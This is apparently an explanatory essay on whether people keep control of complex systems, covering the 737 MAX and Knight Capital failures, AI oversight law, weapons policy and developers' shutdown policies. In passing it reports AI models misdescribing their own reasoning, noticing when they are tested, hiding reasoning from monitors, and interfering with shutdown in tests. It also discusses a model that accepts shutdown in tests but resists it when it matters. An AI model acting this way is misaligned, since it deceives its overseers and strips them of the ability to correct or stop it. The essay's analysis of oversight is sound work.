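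The study measured ratings of control and intentional binding. Both concern the feeling of agency, so neither could show a gain in actual control. The explanations might have increased actual control if they had helped people to anticipate the car and take over in time, but a driver who only learns why her car has just turned left has no more control over it than before. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, noted that no direct measure of a user's actual agency exists. They regard explanation as one possible first step towards such agency because it can help people to choose a better action next time, but this still requires that the user have an action to choose.

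### What the experts know

A user could reasonably leave the mechanism to specialists, as she does with her car, but even specialists don't fully know how large language models work. *Interpretability* research tries to find out what happens inside these models. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. Understanding that fraction took a few hours of work for a prompt of a few dozen words.

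Users can't reliably learn how a model reached an answer by asking it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked it how it had done the sum, its answer described the method children learn at school instead.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it was now concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

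One reason for the hurry is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning traces like those in Palod's experiment may therefore become a poorer guide as models improve.

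Translating a model's internal activity into words has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone:

internal numbers → description in words → reconstructed numbers

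Training rewards the pair when the two sets of numbers match, so a description that leaves out something important should score badly. But training does not directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could, in principle, use ordinary words as a private code, so a description could read well and still mislead people. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, they found cases in which its internal activity marked a situation as a test although nothing it wrote mentioned this.

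Anthropic already builds monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers have misread networks as tangled. He looked at neurons, the small units that make up a network, in a model called Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning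 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, agree that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, though these neurons usually detect harmful text less well than purpose-built classifiers do.

If Cammarata is right, experts may learn much more about these models fairly soon. But to predict what a model will do, they need to know how its parts work together as well as what each part does. A person could know the job of every employee at a bank and still be unable to say whether it will lend her money.

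When a user approves of a language model's purposes, she is approving of a description that somebody else has given her, so her approval means less if the description is wrong. She could check a description of her thermostat within a week, but nobody can yet fully check one of a large language model. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for training a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computers, and found that most of them seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A user who approved of a model because she was told it had forgotten how to hack would be relying on a false description if the knowledge was only hidden.

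### When a track record is enough

It is unreasonable to demand complete knowledge of a mechanism before trusting it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and recommends treating them as provisional and trying to refute them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the assumption that people trust only what they understand, and suggests they may also need trust because explaining is difficult. For some 70 years, doctors relied on aspirin's results when prescribing it because nobody knew how it worked, and airline passengers who don't understand jet engines rely on engineers' knowledge of them.

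How much a track record proves depends first on its length. If a system has handled *n* independent cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about

3/*n*

of such cases. After 1,000 faultless letters, a user can be fairly sure that her chatbot spoils fewer than three in a thousand, which is good enough for letters she reads before sending. To show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, somebody would need about three million cases without a failure. Few people would want to collect them by trial if each failure might kill someone.

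The record must also come from cases like those the system will face. The lights at Minnechaug had run for nine years before the malware arrived, but those years did not show how they would respond to it. Failures must be visible too, and a lender's records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. Finally, the system must behave in use as it did in testing. Unlike aspirin, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests may not continue in use.

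Users can reasonably trust experts on a system when those experts can find its faults and have good reason to report them. Aircraft come close to meeting both conditions, because engineers can usually trace a failure to a part and independent investigators study crashes. Experts on a language model can trace far fewer of its failures to a cause, and many of those who know the model best work for the company that sells it.

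People can sometimes compile a system's track record themselves. Adenuga and Dodge describe how Shipt, an American grocery delivery service, replaced a pay formula its workers understood with one they could not see. The workers sent screenshots of their pay to a calculator outside the company's system, which added up the amounts and showed what had changed. They still didn't know the new formula, but they knew how it affected their wages. A department that knew this much about its lights could vote on them sensibly at its next meeting, but Shipt's workers had no meeting where they could vote on the formula.

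## Why do complex systems escape people who have both knowledge and a switch?

In March 2019 an automatic system began pushing down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. Unlike Shipt's workers, the pilots had a procedure for this and switches that disconnected the system, and they used the switches within 40 seconds. About three minutes later the plane hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

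In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its own malfunctioning trading software, although its staff could have disconnected the software from the stock market at any moment. The firm lost more than $460 million.

### Four requirements

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, whose definition of control excludes foregone conclusions, also sets out what people need in order to have control.

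- *Setting and resetting goals.* People must be able to choose goals they have a realistic chance of reaching, and to change them when things go wrong. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can still save her holiday by booking a later flight.
- *A working control loop.* Sensing, deciding and intervening must all work, and go on working.
- *Enough capacity.* The people and their equipment must have an adequate response to whatever disturbs them. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this test, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year.
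- *Agreement between goals.* The goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. A company fails here if one manager keeps hiring staff to raise output while another keeps dismissing them to cut costs.

An off switch gives people one way to intervene, and knowledge of the machine helps them decide what to do. Together these meet only part of the second requirement, so it is less surprising that people who have both can still lose control.

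Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Their example is a heater that could warm a room in a blizzard but never runs at full power because somebody has set it to save fuel. Similarly, a switch that nobody will press in time adds to what people can do but not to what they will do.

### Flight 302

The 737 MAX's engines are bigger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tends to push the nose up when the plane is already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle like the older models. When a sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

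MCAS worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It ran for about nine seconds at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with an electric trim switch under their thumb, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle sensors.

Most pilots first heard of MCAS after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, because Boeing had not described it in the flight manual. In November the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to add instructions for a similar failure. If the stabilizer kept moving by itself, pilots were to flip two cut-out switches and leave them that way. According to a note, they could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the control column.

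The cut-out switches worked on the evening before the Lion Air crash, when another crew had the same fault in the same plane, used them and flew on safely to Jakarta. But the switches cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer, so they disable the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. The stabilizer then stays where it is unless the pilots move it by turning a wheel beside their knees.

The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A stabilizer position of 4 is neutral, and at lower positions the stabilizer pushes the nose down.

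| Minutes after the sensor failed | What happened | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left sensor starts to go wrong and soon reads 74.5°, while the right never exceeds 15.3° | 5.6 |
| 0:39 | The pilots engage the autopilot, which lowers the nose and disconnects after 32 seconds | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | MCAS runs for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
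| 1:38 | MCAS runs for about seven seconds | About 0.4 |
| 1:44 | The captain trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | The pilots use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 1:59 | MCAS sends another command and nothing moves | 2.3 |
| 3:05 | The first officer tries the wheel and reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | The pilots have turned the switches back on | 2.3 |
| 4:37 | MCAS runs for about five seconds | 1.0 |
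| 5:00 | The recording ends | |

(The position of 0.4 is an estimate from the speed at which MCAS moves the stabilizer.)

The cut-out switches worked as Boeing had designed them to, as the failed command at 1:59 confirms. But they froze the stabilizer at 2.3, well below the 4.6 it had been at before MCAS started. The pilots cut off the electric trim a little too soon, before they had used it to undo what MCAS had done. The captain had raised the stabilizer by about 1.9 in nine seconds of trimming, and at that rate he needed roughly another 11 seconds to get back to 4.6.

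They then had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) to hold the nose up. Meanwhile the plane was getting faster. The false angle had made the captain's airspeed reading wrong, and because the speed readings on the two sides of the cockpit now differed, a computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. No alarm alerted the crew to this. The engines stayed near take-off power, nobody pulled the levers back, and the plane passed its maximum speed 43 seconds after the cut-out. At such speeds the air presses so hard on the tail that the wheel can be almost impossible to turn.

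The pilots probably turned the switches back on because they needed the electric trim. They used it only briefly, and MCAS started again.

Investigators disagree about whether the pilots could have saved the plane. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and described the dive as "unrecoverable". French and American investigators sharply criticised the report. The Americans accepted that MCAS was a cause but thought a crew following existing procedures could have recovered.

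The pilots might well have landed safely if they had used less engine power and trimmed for 11 more seconds. But they had to work this out in the 38 seconds between the first MCAS command and the cut-out, while the captain's control column shook, falsely warning him of a stall.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

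In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused the signal that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed.

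1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sends staff automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acts on them.
2. When trading begins, seven servers handle the new orders correctly. The eighth starts Power Peg, which has no counter and keeps sending orders to the market after it has filled the customers' requests.
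3. Senior staff see a huge position building up in one account. The account has a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforces it. The monitoring screen doesn't show the limit, and it falls behind because there are so many trades. The account also collects trades from several sources, so staff cannot quickly tell where these are coming from.
4. The technology team looks for the fault while the program goes on trading.
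5. In one attempt to fix it, the team removes the new code from the seven healthy servers. They still have Power Peg underneath, so new orders now set it off there too.
6. After about 45 minutes Knight stops the orders. The program has turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Closing these positions caused the loss of over $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would also pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

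The attempted fix was to undo the change, which restored a program that nobody had tested for seven years. It was a reasonable thing to try. When a system fails just after a change, undoing the change is usually a good idea, and it feels safe because it restores something that used to work.

Disconnecting the program would have worked whatever the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. While they tried to repair the program, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so a five-minute discussion about whether to disconnect it would have cost about $50 million.

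The four requirements help to locate what failed in each case.

| Requirement | Flight 302 | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting goals | Worked: the pilots gave up their route and asked to return to the airport | Staff kept trying to repair the program when they needed to stop it |
| Control loop | A false angle, a cut-out at the wrong moment and a wheel that would not turn | Unread e-mails, a slow monitor and a fix that spread the fault |
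| Capacity | Two people's strength against the force of the air on the tail | A few people against about 1,500 trades a second |
| Agreement between goals | MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to climb | The program went on filling orders that it had already filled |

A failure can belong in more than one row. Chin and colleagues make this point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. The seal lacked the capacity to work in the cold, but NASA's goal of launching frequently also conflicted with its goal of launching safely. Boeing had a comparable conflict with the MAX. It wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s without expensive simulator training, which gave it a reason to say little about MCAS.

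### Connections, speed and signals

Knight's staff knew how to fill an order, and the first officer of flight 302 suggested the right switches with only 361 hours of flying experience. They lacked knowledge of how the parts of their systems affected one another. On flight 302, one bad sensor triggered a false stall warning, put wrong speeds and altitudes on the captain's display, caused the autopilot to lower the nose, left the automatic throttle without commands, and activated MCAS. At Knight, three harmless-looking decisions over nine years (leaving old code in place, moving a counter and reusing a signal) became dangerous only when a technician missed a server.

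Such connections multiply faster than the parts do. Among *n* parts there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs that might affect each other. That makes 45 pairs for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100, before anyone considers combinations of three or more. Engineers keep most of these pairs apart, but someone who has mastered every part may still not know which connections remain.

People can discover a connection while the system is running if it runs slowly enough. The school at Minnechaug had 18 months to investigate its lights. The pilots had minutes, and Knight lost money every minute it spent investigating. Knowledge that people have to work out on the spot is therefore less useful in fast systems, where prepared responses work better.

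People lose some of the little time they have when warnings come in a form that gives them little reason to act. On flight 302, a caution light marked "anti-ice" came on seconds after the sensor failed, because the fault had affected the sensor's heater. The first officer read it out and the captain acknowledged it, but ice was not their problem. They first mentioned the left angle sensor when they went back to the light, more than four minutes after the failure. Knight's e-mails, by contrast, named the right piece of software an hour and a half early but looked like routine messages.

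### Skills that fade

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator must watch a machine that seldom fails and take over when it does. The operator then needs more than ordinary skill, because something unusual has happened, but has had less practice.

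Bainbridge saw that this problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and they rely on skills their successors never had a chance to learn. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Recent evidence about AI supports this. Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. Patients or workloads may also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

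Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Failing to gain a skill in this way has the same long-run effect as losing it.

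Chin and colleagues treat this as a loss of capacity, since people who have lost a skill have fewer responses available. Flight 302 isn't a clear example, because its captain had never had much chance to acquire the skill he needed and so probably hadn't lost it. Only 103 of his 8,122 hours of experience were in the MAX, and his training on how it differed from older 737s was on a computer.

### When stopping costs too much

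People who shut down a system they depend on may have to restart it before they have fixed it. The pilots of flight 302 stopped MCAS by turning off switches that also cut the electric trim. They could not hold the nose up for long without the trim, and they turned the switches back on although their instructions were to leave them off.

Usually the dependence shows earlier, in how long people hesitate. Suppose that someone suspects a fault in a machine. If the fault is real, leaving the machine on will do harm *H*, and stopping it will cost *S* either way. On average, stopping is the better choice only if the probability of a fault is greater than

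*S*/*H*

Suppose a machine might cause $20,000 of harm and stopping it costs $200. Its operators should stop it once they think the harm is at least 1% likely. If so many people come to rely on the machine that stopping it costs $15,000, the operators should wait until they are 75% sure. The switch still works, but they now need much stronger evidence before using it, and if the signals are slow or misleading, they may not get that evidence in time.

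Knight's customers relied on it to trade, so disconnecting was expensive even when nothing was wrong. The same was true of grounding the MAX fleet. After the Lion Air crash, regulators let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. They grounded the fleet only after flight 302 crashed a little over four months later, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The expense of grounding hundreds of planes gave regulators a reason to want more evidence than one crash, though that doesn't prove it was why they waited.

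People who depend on a system can still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate a great deal may still keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The replacement options matter most here because they lower *S*. A hospital that can go back to paper records for a day can reasonably switch off its computers on a fairly weak suspicion.

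### The corridor joins the building

Suppose the university connects the corridor lights to a system that also runs the building's heating, ventilation, door locks and burglar alarm. The staff still vote on their lights and know that the lights go off after ten minutes without movement. They also get a wall switch. If the lights were not connected to the other equipment, the staff would control both the lamps and the choice of system, but here each of the five causes could weaken that control.

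| Cause | What might happen | Effect on the staff's control |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden connections | They vote to cut the ten minutes to two, and the ventilation, which uses the same sensor, stops whenever a seminar sits still | They can still decide, but they don't know what they are deciding |
| Speed | Someone turns off the lights, and a fault immediately unlocks every door on the floor | The vote and the switch both come too late |
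| Bad signals | The lights look normal while the heating runs every weekend, and the bill arrives months later | They have no reason to use their vote |
| Loss of skill | The last caretaker who could rewire the corridor retires | They can vote the system out but must wait much longer to be rid of it |
| Dependence | The insurer requires the alarm, and the alarm needs the sensors | They can remove the sensors only by closing the building |

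In most of these cases, the staff would keep control of their lamps, since the wall switch still turns them off. They would lose more control over the choice of system, because the effects of a vote become harder to foresee and reverse as other things come to rely on the sensors. The staff might not notice this and could remain content, since the lights would behave as before and still be on the meeting's agenda.

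The department would also be one of many in the building. If the ventilation stopped during seminars on another floor, the people there would be affected by a decision they had no say in.

### Can complex systems stay controllable?

An engineer could reply that all this describes bad design. People can keep a complex system under control by restricting what each part may do, making it stop automatically at set limits, and practising how to stop it themselves. The two disasters provide considerable evidence for this.

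Boeing, for example, narrowed what MCAS is permitted to do. The revised version compares both angle sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5° or more. On flight 302 they differed by about 50°, so the revised version would not have started. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. These changes help pilots even when they don't know what is wrong.

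Knight could have had an automatic limit. In 45 minutes it built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the program within about a second if it had been able to block orders. Knight already knew how to do this. The SEC noted that one of the firm's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits. The SEC also thought that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the episode.

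Stock exchanges use automatic stops on a larger scale. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close before mid-afternoon. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Because the halts were automatic, nobody had to decide during a panic whether the fall was bad enough to stop trading.

An aborted take-off is a good example of a rehearsed stop. Before every flight, pilots work out a speed called V1. They brake if something serious fails before the plane reaches V1, but after V1 they take off and deal with the problem in the air. They practise both in simulators. Knight's staff lacked this kind of guidance, which settles beforehand when to give up. But such guidance can be narrow. On flight 302, an automatic voice called V1 as usual, and the sensor failed 12 seconds later.

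These measures, like the limits a commander sets on a weapon before launch, work best against failures somebody has imagined. In October 2011 Knight mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system responsible but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and ten months later one of them did. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments to keep a leak in one from sinking the ship. Chin and colleagues note that it could have stayed afloat with four flooded, but the iceberg opened five.

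According to Chin and colleagues, restrictions that keep a part in line with the whole also often leave it with fewer ways to respond to trouble. The revised MCAS, for example, gives no help when its sensors disagree, even if the plane is at a dangerous angle. That limit is acceptable for MCAS because planes seldom need it, but a similar limit would be a bad choice for a system that has to keep working, such as a ventilator in intensive care.

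The reply is therefore right about many systems, as long as their owners accept the loss of usefulness and keep looking for new connections. It is harder to apply to software that can find its own ways around a restriction. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the means of stopping such software should not depend on the software itself. Someone should also test it occasionally on an ordinary working day, when people will notice what else it shuts down.

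## What do laws and AI developers require?

Laws and company policies strongly influence who has the access needed to test an off switch on an ordinary working day. They also affect who must understand a system and who chooses its purposes. Three of the most detailed sets of rules are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a US directive on autonomous weapons, and a text that governments have negotiated at the United Nations. AI developers have published documents about the values they want their models to have and whether a model should let people shut it down.

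### The loan officer's stop button

The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applications or AI in a medical device. If a bank buys a scoring system and asks a loan officer to oversee it, the supplier must enable her to do five things, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

- *Understand limits.* She can learn what the system does well and badly, and watch it for faults. She might know, for instance, that it is unreliable for people who have just moved to the country.
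- *Resist over-reliance.* She can stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias.
- *Interpret output.* She can tell that a score of 50 means 50 points and not a 50% chance of repayment.
- *Override.* She can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output.
- *Stop.* She can intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

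None of this requires her to know how the system calculates a score, and the florist didn't need that kind of knowledge either. The item on over-reliance looks weakest, because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the experiments with flat prices, a note pointing out unusual flats helped people catch the model's mistakes. A bank might achieve more by flagging odd applications than by reminding its staff that they are biased.

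The power to override the software gives the loan officer what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. If she has two minutes for each application, the software will still make most decisions. The article sets no minimum time for review.

The words "in a safe state" also matter, because the switches on flight 302 stopped the software but left the plane in danger. A loan system can halt safely by leaving applications in a queue for a human, but it is harder to say what a safe halt would be for software that runs an electricity network. The Act requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier might argue that a system that must keep running should not have a stop button.

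When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

Article 14 doesn't require the loan officer to approve of the system's purpose. The supplier states the purpose, and the Act bans the worst purposes. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

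The bank does not yet have to comply with Article 14. The rules for high-risk systems like this one were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that delayed them came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

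### Approving a weapon twice

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main American rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force, but the directive doesn't require a human to approve each target.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning an operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Since supervised weapons are only one kind of autonomous weapon, the directive does not rule out off-the-loop weapons.

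The directive's requirements for understanding resemble what Wood expects of his commander. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and give them clear feedback on the weapon's status. Operators and their commanders must also learn what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. To promote good purposes, the directive relies on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the department's five ethical principles for AI.

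One of those principles is that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Operators must have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

The directive also requires something like the department meeting. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. If a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings later change so much that the approval no longer covers them, the officials must review the weapon again. Before a weapon enters service, they must also check that programmers have shown they can quickly correct unintended behaviour.

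Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised ones that defend a base or ship against sudden attack, as long as they target objects and not people. An off switch can therefore partly make up for less scrutiny beforehand. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover mines.

A weapon's classification may depend more on policy than on what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator selects the targets, even though the weapons can operate fully autonomously. People control such a weapon while the policy lasts, but a new order could end that control without any change to the hardware.

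On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, to warn that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, and the deadline fell on 3 September, so parts of the 2023 rules may no longer apply.

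### Three words at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under a treaty on conventional weapons. By December 2025 their draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase could be read broadly, and the chair had asked delegates whether it would allow people to exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selected its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

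The original wording of the phrase was dropped. At the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing the order to "control and human judgment". The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Israel welcomed the change because the old wording might suggest that humans must keep control throughout an operation. Israel thought people could also exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its limits, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the new one.

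One proposed addition would have required humans to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon was operating. Singapore objected that nobody could do this with an air-defence system, which may have only seconds to respond. Bangladesh, by contrast, did not want the draft's reference to control exercised "directly or indirectly" to reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

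The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between these two. It said that the laws of war require humans to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It wanted the draft's measures, such as limits on targets, area and duration, to be compulsory, while Canada did not regard them as existing obligations. The ICRC also pointed out that some of the measures require only that a user be able to set a limit, not that she set one. On this reading, the measures protect a commander's ability to exercise control, but she might still launch the weapon on its default settings.

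Delegates also disagreed about how much people should have to understand. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. By August, the draft again included a similar requirement, but for how the weapons operate. ICRC (2026) linked the requirement to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, since someone who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot limit its effects.

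According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus. In UN records of the discussion, Turkey says it understands "control and human judgment" as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control. Then in November, the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The new wording is therefore not legally binding, although the existing laws of war still are.

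### Good values and the right to stop a model

A commander can set an anti-tank weapon to search a particular square on the map, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI model might do. Developers therefore try to give their models good values as well as rules. None of three leading developers proposes to do without human oversight, although a stop control might seem unnecessary if these efforts succeeded completely.

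In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company hopes its models will have. Anthropic wants Claude to be good, but for now it wants Claude's commitment not to undermine human oversight to take priority over its other values, including its ethical ones. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work, escape or resist shutdown to get its way.

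OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of it, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This is close to Yampolskiy's aligned control, in which a machine tries to work out what a person intended.

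Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is the most explicit of the three. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

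Anthropic gives the fullest argument for wanting both good values and a stop control. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Training is imperfect, so a developer may give a model bad values without noticing.
2. If the model's values are good, letting people stop it does little harm, because they will seldom have a reason to.
3. If its values are bad, stopping it might prevent a disaster.
4. Nobody can yet tell reliably which kind of model they have.
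5. Developers should therefore want a model that lets people stop it, even if they think its values are probably good.

How probable would good values have to be before people could do without the control? Let *q* be the probability that the model's values are bad, *H* the harm that people would prevent by stopping a bad model, and *L* the loss when they stop a good one by mistake. The control is worth having if

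*qH* > (1 − *q*)*L*

If *H* is a thousand times as large as *L*, this is true whenever *q* is more than about 0.1%. People would need to be more than 99.9% sure of the model's values before they could reasonably give up the control. If the control worked only half the time, they would still need to be about 99.8% sure.

One objection is that developers try to train a model to accept shutdown, just as they try to train its other values, and if they can't verify those values, they can't fully verify this one either. A model with bad values might accept shutdown in tests and resist it when it mattered. The argument therefore supports building a stop control that works without the model's cooperation more than it supports relying on the model's promise. Still, accepting shutdown is a much narrower trait than being good, so researchers can at least test it more directly.

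Anthropic also differs from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about why a machine should not disable its off switch. Their robot leaves the switch working because it is unsure what its user wants, so it may disable the switch once it is confident. Anthropic wants Claude to support oversight even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, which would remove that weakness if the training worked.

### How far outsiders can check

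In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

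METR described the company's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. This level of assurance is far below 99.9% confidence that a model has good values.

METR agreed on the grounds that the model can't do much harm, so its verdict may not hold for a more capable successor, even one with the same values. For the same reason, the review isn't evidence that Claude's values are good.

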